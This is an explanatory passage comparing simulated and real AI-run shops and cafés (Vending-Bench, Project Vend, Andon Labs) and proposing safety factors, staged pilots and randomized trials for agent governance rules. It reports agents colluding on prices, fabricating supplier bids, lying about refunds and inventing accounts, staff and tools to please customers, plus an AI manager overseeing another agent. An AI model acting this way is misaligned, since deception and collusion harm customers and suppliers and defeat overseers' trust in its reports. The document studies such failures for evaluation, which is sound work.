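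Andon Labs and Anthropic then opened a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, partly to see how the simulation research would carry over. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. After a customer pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

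By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users. No agent had made a meaningful profit, although the staff regularly intervened. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered another a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

Larger businesses followed in 2026. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026), a talk by the company's co-founder, gives figures for a San Francisco store run by successive Claude models. Between March and late June, the store took in $17,194 and spent $15,744 on running the models alone. A Stockholm café run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, in under three months. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the agent's ordering mistakes. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes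 for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling.

Vending-Bench correctly predicted poor management. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the simulated year, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models earn only a small fraction of that. The simulation also gave some warning of dishonesty. Petersson describes simulated agents that fixed prices with competitors, invented rival offers when bargaining with suppliers and lied about refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had set a record average balance of $11,182 in the competitive version while fabricating suppliers' bids.

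The real agents were dishonest too, but usually for a different reason. In nearly all the deception Andon Labs found in its 2025 machines, the agent made something up to please a customer. An agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a program that filled Amazon shopping carts, and another invented a pricing team and named its four members. The agents in the offices also gave away money they should have kept, whereas the simulated agents kept money they owed to customers.

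This contrast affects which rules look useful. A rule that guarantees refunds would fix a problem in the simulation but do little in an office where the agent already gives refunds too freely. A cap on discounts might help in the office but do little in the simulation. The models may explain part of the contrast, because Petersson's team first noticed the misconduct with Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the models in the 2025 shops. But the newer agent in the Stockholm café was also easy to fool. When a customer wrote that he had been given a 99 per cent discount, it told him to mention the discount to the barista.

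The real shops were also partly artificial. In the first one, Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool couldn't send real emails. At the AI companies, customers tried to trick the agents several times a day. Andon Labs welcomed this as free testing but admits it may have made the shops less realistic. Ordinary office workers might have bargained less, so the machines' losses may overstate how badly the same agents would do elsewhere.

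Andon Labs also used the real businesses to improve the simulation. The second version of Vending-Bench added dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. This makes the simulation more realistic, but its resemblance to the real businesses is no longer independent evidence of its accuracy.

The evidence about rules for many agents is indirect. In the real shops, the agent deals mostly with people, so nobody can observe whether it would join a cartel with another shop's agent. Arena has competing agents, but it doesn't measure how they respond to a regulator. The comparison still gives information about the agents' dispositions, which a simulation of a larger market would need to get right. It also shows that a simulated agent and a real one can err in opposite directions, so researchers can't assume that the sandbox consistently understates or overstates problems.

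### Rules tried on live agents

None of the experiments on SWARM, the Cournot market or the fishery applied its rules to deployed agents. Among the shops, the closest to a live test of a governance rule was a second phase of the office experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In that phase, the shop had a newer Claude model and better tools. It also had a manager, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

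Under the approval rule, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of an item. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but that was only about one in nine. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money in spite of the manager. One likely reason the manager performed poorly is that it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. A simulation with a scripted auditor would not reveal this problem.

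A simpler rule seems to have worked better. The shopkeeper had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts the rule among its most effective changes.

Neither result isolates the effect of the rule, because Anthropic also changed the model, the prompts and the tools, and its staff grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic gives no results for either rule in Vending-Bench, so the simulated and real effects can't be compared. The Stockholm café's results are also confounded. They improved somewhat after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini, but Gemini had managed the café during the unusual weeks of publicity after it opened.

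Petersson describes a method that could produce cleaner evidence. His team copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's full history, and simulates what happens next as many times as they like. They first used it after a radio station run by Gemini had played a Wehrmacht marching song at a listener's request. They couldn't rerun the live broadcast to measure how often that would happen, so they replayed the request in simulation 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, although 25 refusals are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 per cent.

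The same method could test a governance rule. A researcher could copy the café just before the customer claimed his discount and replay the exchange with and without a rule requiring proof for discounts. The copied history seems to make the agent less likely to suspect a test, at least for the first few messages. But everyone the agent deals with after the copy is made is simulated, so the method works best for rules that act within one conversation.

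### Multiplying by a safety factor

Engineers who don't fully trust a calculation design a structure to carry several times the expected load. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose a similar margin for simulations. If agents fail at a rate $p$ in the simulation, an organisation would assume that they will fail at a rate of $p\times n$ in deployment. The safety factor $n$ should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment, and larger for a complex environment. With a simulated failure rate of 2 per cent and a factor of 5, the organisation would plan for 10 per cent.

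This is a sensible way to decide how much money to risk in a pilot, but the formula needs care when the simulated failure rate is high or zero. Multiplying a rate of 30 per cent by five gives an impossible 150 per cent. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this, and gives 68 per cent. A rate of zero stays at zero whatever the factor. If there were no failures in 50 runs, it is safer to start from the highest rate that would plausibly produce that result, about 6 per cent, and plan for 30 per cent.

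The factor should come from experience. If an organisation's last three pilots failed at two, three and eight times the simulated rate, a factor of 3 would have been too low for one of them. Without such a record, the factor is a judgement about how far to trust the simulation.

No safety factor can correct an effect with the wrong sign. If a fine reduces fraud by 10 percentage points in the sandbox but increases it by 3 in deployment, no positive multiplier turns the first figure into the second. Applying a factor to each condition separately does not help either, because the choice of factors then decides the verdict. Suppose the failure rate is 6 per cent without a rule and 4 per cent with it. A factor of 3 for both gives 18 and 12 per cent, so the rule still appears to reduce failures. Someone who expects agents to learn to evade the rule might keep the factor of 3 for the condition without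 it but use 5 for the condition with it, which gives 20 per cent, so the rule appears to increase failures. Only evidence about how real agents react to the rule could justify the choice.

### Testing in stages

Reid and colleagues recommend testing a multi-agent system in four stages, each with more exposure to real harm: simple simulations, a realistic but isolated sandbox, a small pilot with extra controls, and full deployment with monitoring. If the results of a new stage conflict with those of an earlier one, the organisation should find out why before continuing. These stages are meant to reveal how a system can fail. To measure whether a rule helps, an organisation would also need to assign the rule at random and write down its predictions in advance.

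For example, if a marketplace were considering the $100 deposit, its researchers would register before each stage how much they expect fraud to fall, how many honest sellers they expect to lose, and which results would make them stop. They could also ask a few experienced fraud investigators for forecasts made without the simulation. If those forecasts are just as accurate, the simulation has added little.

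After ordinary sandbox runs, another team would optimise agents to make money at the marketplace's expense. These attackers should be able to open new accounts, work together and spend a realistic budget, so the researchers can learn how much the cheapest profitable attack costs. Reid and colleagues suggest further disturbances, such as broken tools, contradictory goals and missing information. They also note that developers' desire to meet deadlines conflicts with looking hard for faults. The attacking team should therefore be independent, or its pay should depend on finding real weaknesses.

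The next step is a small live pilot with a limit on losses. It is mainly useful for revealing problems nobody anticipated, such as honest sellers who can't pay the deposit because their owner's bank blocks it. A pilot is usually too small to measure the deposit's effect on fraud. If 500 trades without the deposit include 10 frauds and 500 trades with it include 5, chance alone could easily explain the difference. Pilot results can also look too good. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra human oversight may hide problems that appear once that oversight is reduced.

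If the pilot goes well, the marketplace can introduce the deposit in randomly chosen places. Ordinary business records are a poor substitute for a random rollout. When Andon Labs asked the café's GPT agent to justify its opening hours, the agent replied that there had been no sales at other times, but the café had never been open then. A marketplace would make a similar mistake if it judged the deposit by the sellers who paid it, because it would have no record of the honest sellers who stayed away.

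Because agents trade with one another, the marketplace should assign whole product categories rather than individual sellers. This takes much more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in fraud from 2 to 1 per cent, it would need about 2,300 trades in each group if the trades were independent. Trades in the same category tend to resemble each other, which multiplies the number needed by roughly

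$$1+(m-1)\,r$$

where $m$ is the number of trades per category and $r$ is the correlation between them. With 100 trades per category and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is about 6. Each group then needs some 13,800 trades, or 138 categories. A marketplace with only 20 categories would have to follow them for longer or accept that it can detect only large effects.

The effect may also fade as operators redesign their agents. Leaving a small random share of categories without the deposit for a year would show whether it does, as long as agents in those categories can't easily move to the others.

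### The cost of waiting

Staged testing takes time, and people may get hurt in the meantime. It also conflicts with Tomašev and colleagues' call to have safeguards in place before large markets of AI agents exist. If a simulation already suggests that a rule prevents fraud, a regulator might reasonably object to leaving half of the market unprotected for the sake of a comparison group. Live tests can also be dangerous, especially if an attack spreads beyond the pilot.

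The reply depends on how likely the rule is to do harm. Suppose a simulation gives a regulator 60 per cent confidence that a rule will prevent $10 million of losses a year, and the alternative is that it will add $5 million. Adopting the rule at once and never testing it is worth $4 million a year on average:

$$0.6\times 10-0.4\times 5=4$$

If the regulator first runs an accurate six-month trial and keeps the rule only if it works, the average benefit rises to $6 million a year. The delay costs about $2 million once, which the regulator recovers within a year. If the regulator were already 95 per cent confident that the rule works, the trial would add only $250,000 a year and the delay would cost more than $4.6 million, so the trial would hardly be worth running.

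The regulator can often act and test at the same time. If it can't introduce a rule everywhere at once, it can choose the order at random and compare the places that have the rule with those still waiting. It can also adopt an urgent rule immediately with an expiry date, and test it while it is in force. A temporary limit on an agent's daily spending is a good candidate, because the simulation only has to show that a dangerous failure is possible, and the regulator can raise the limit if it proves too strict.

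This reply is weaker for rare disasters. If a crash happens once in ten years, a six-month trial will probably include none in either group, and a regulator can't wait for enough crashes to compare. It could measure warning signs instead, such as how far prices move when one large agent fails, but somebody has to show that these signs precede crashes. Attacks in a sandbox may be the best evidence available for a rule meant to prevent such crashes. A regulator that acts on this evidence should still be careful about what it permits in return. If it lets agents trade with ten times as much money because a trading halt worked in simulation, an error in that simulation could make the next crash ten times as large.
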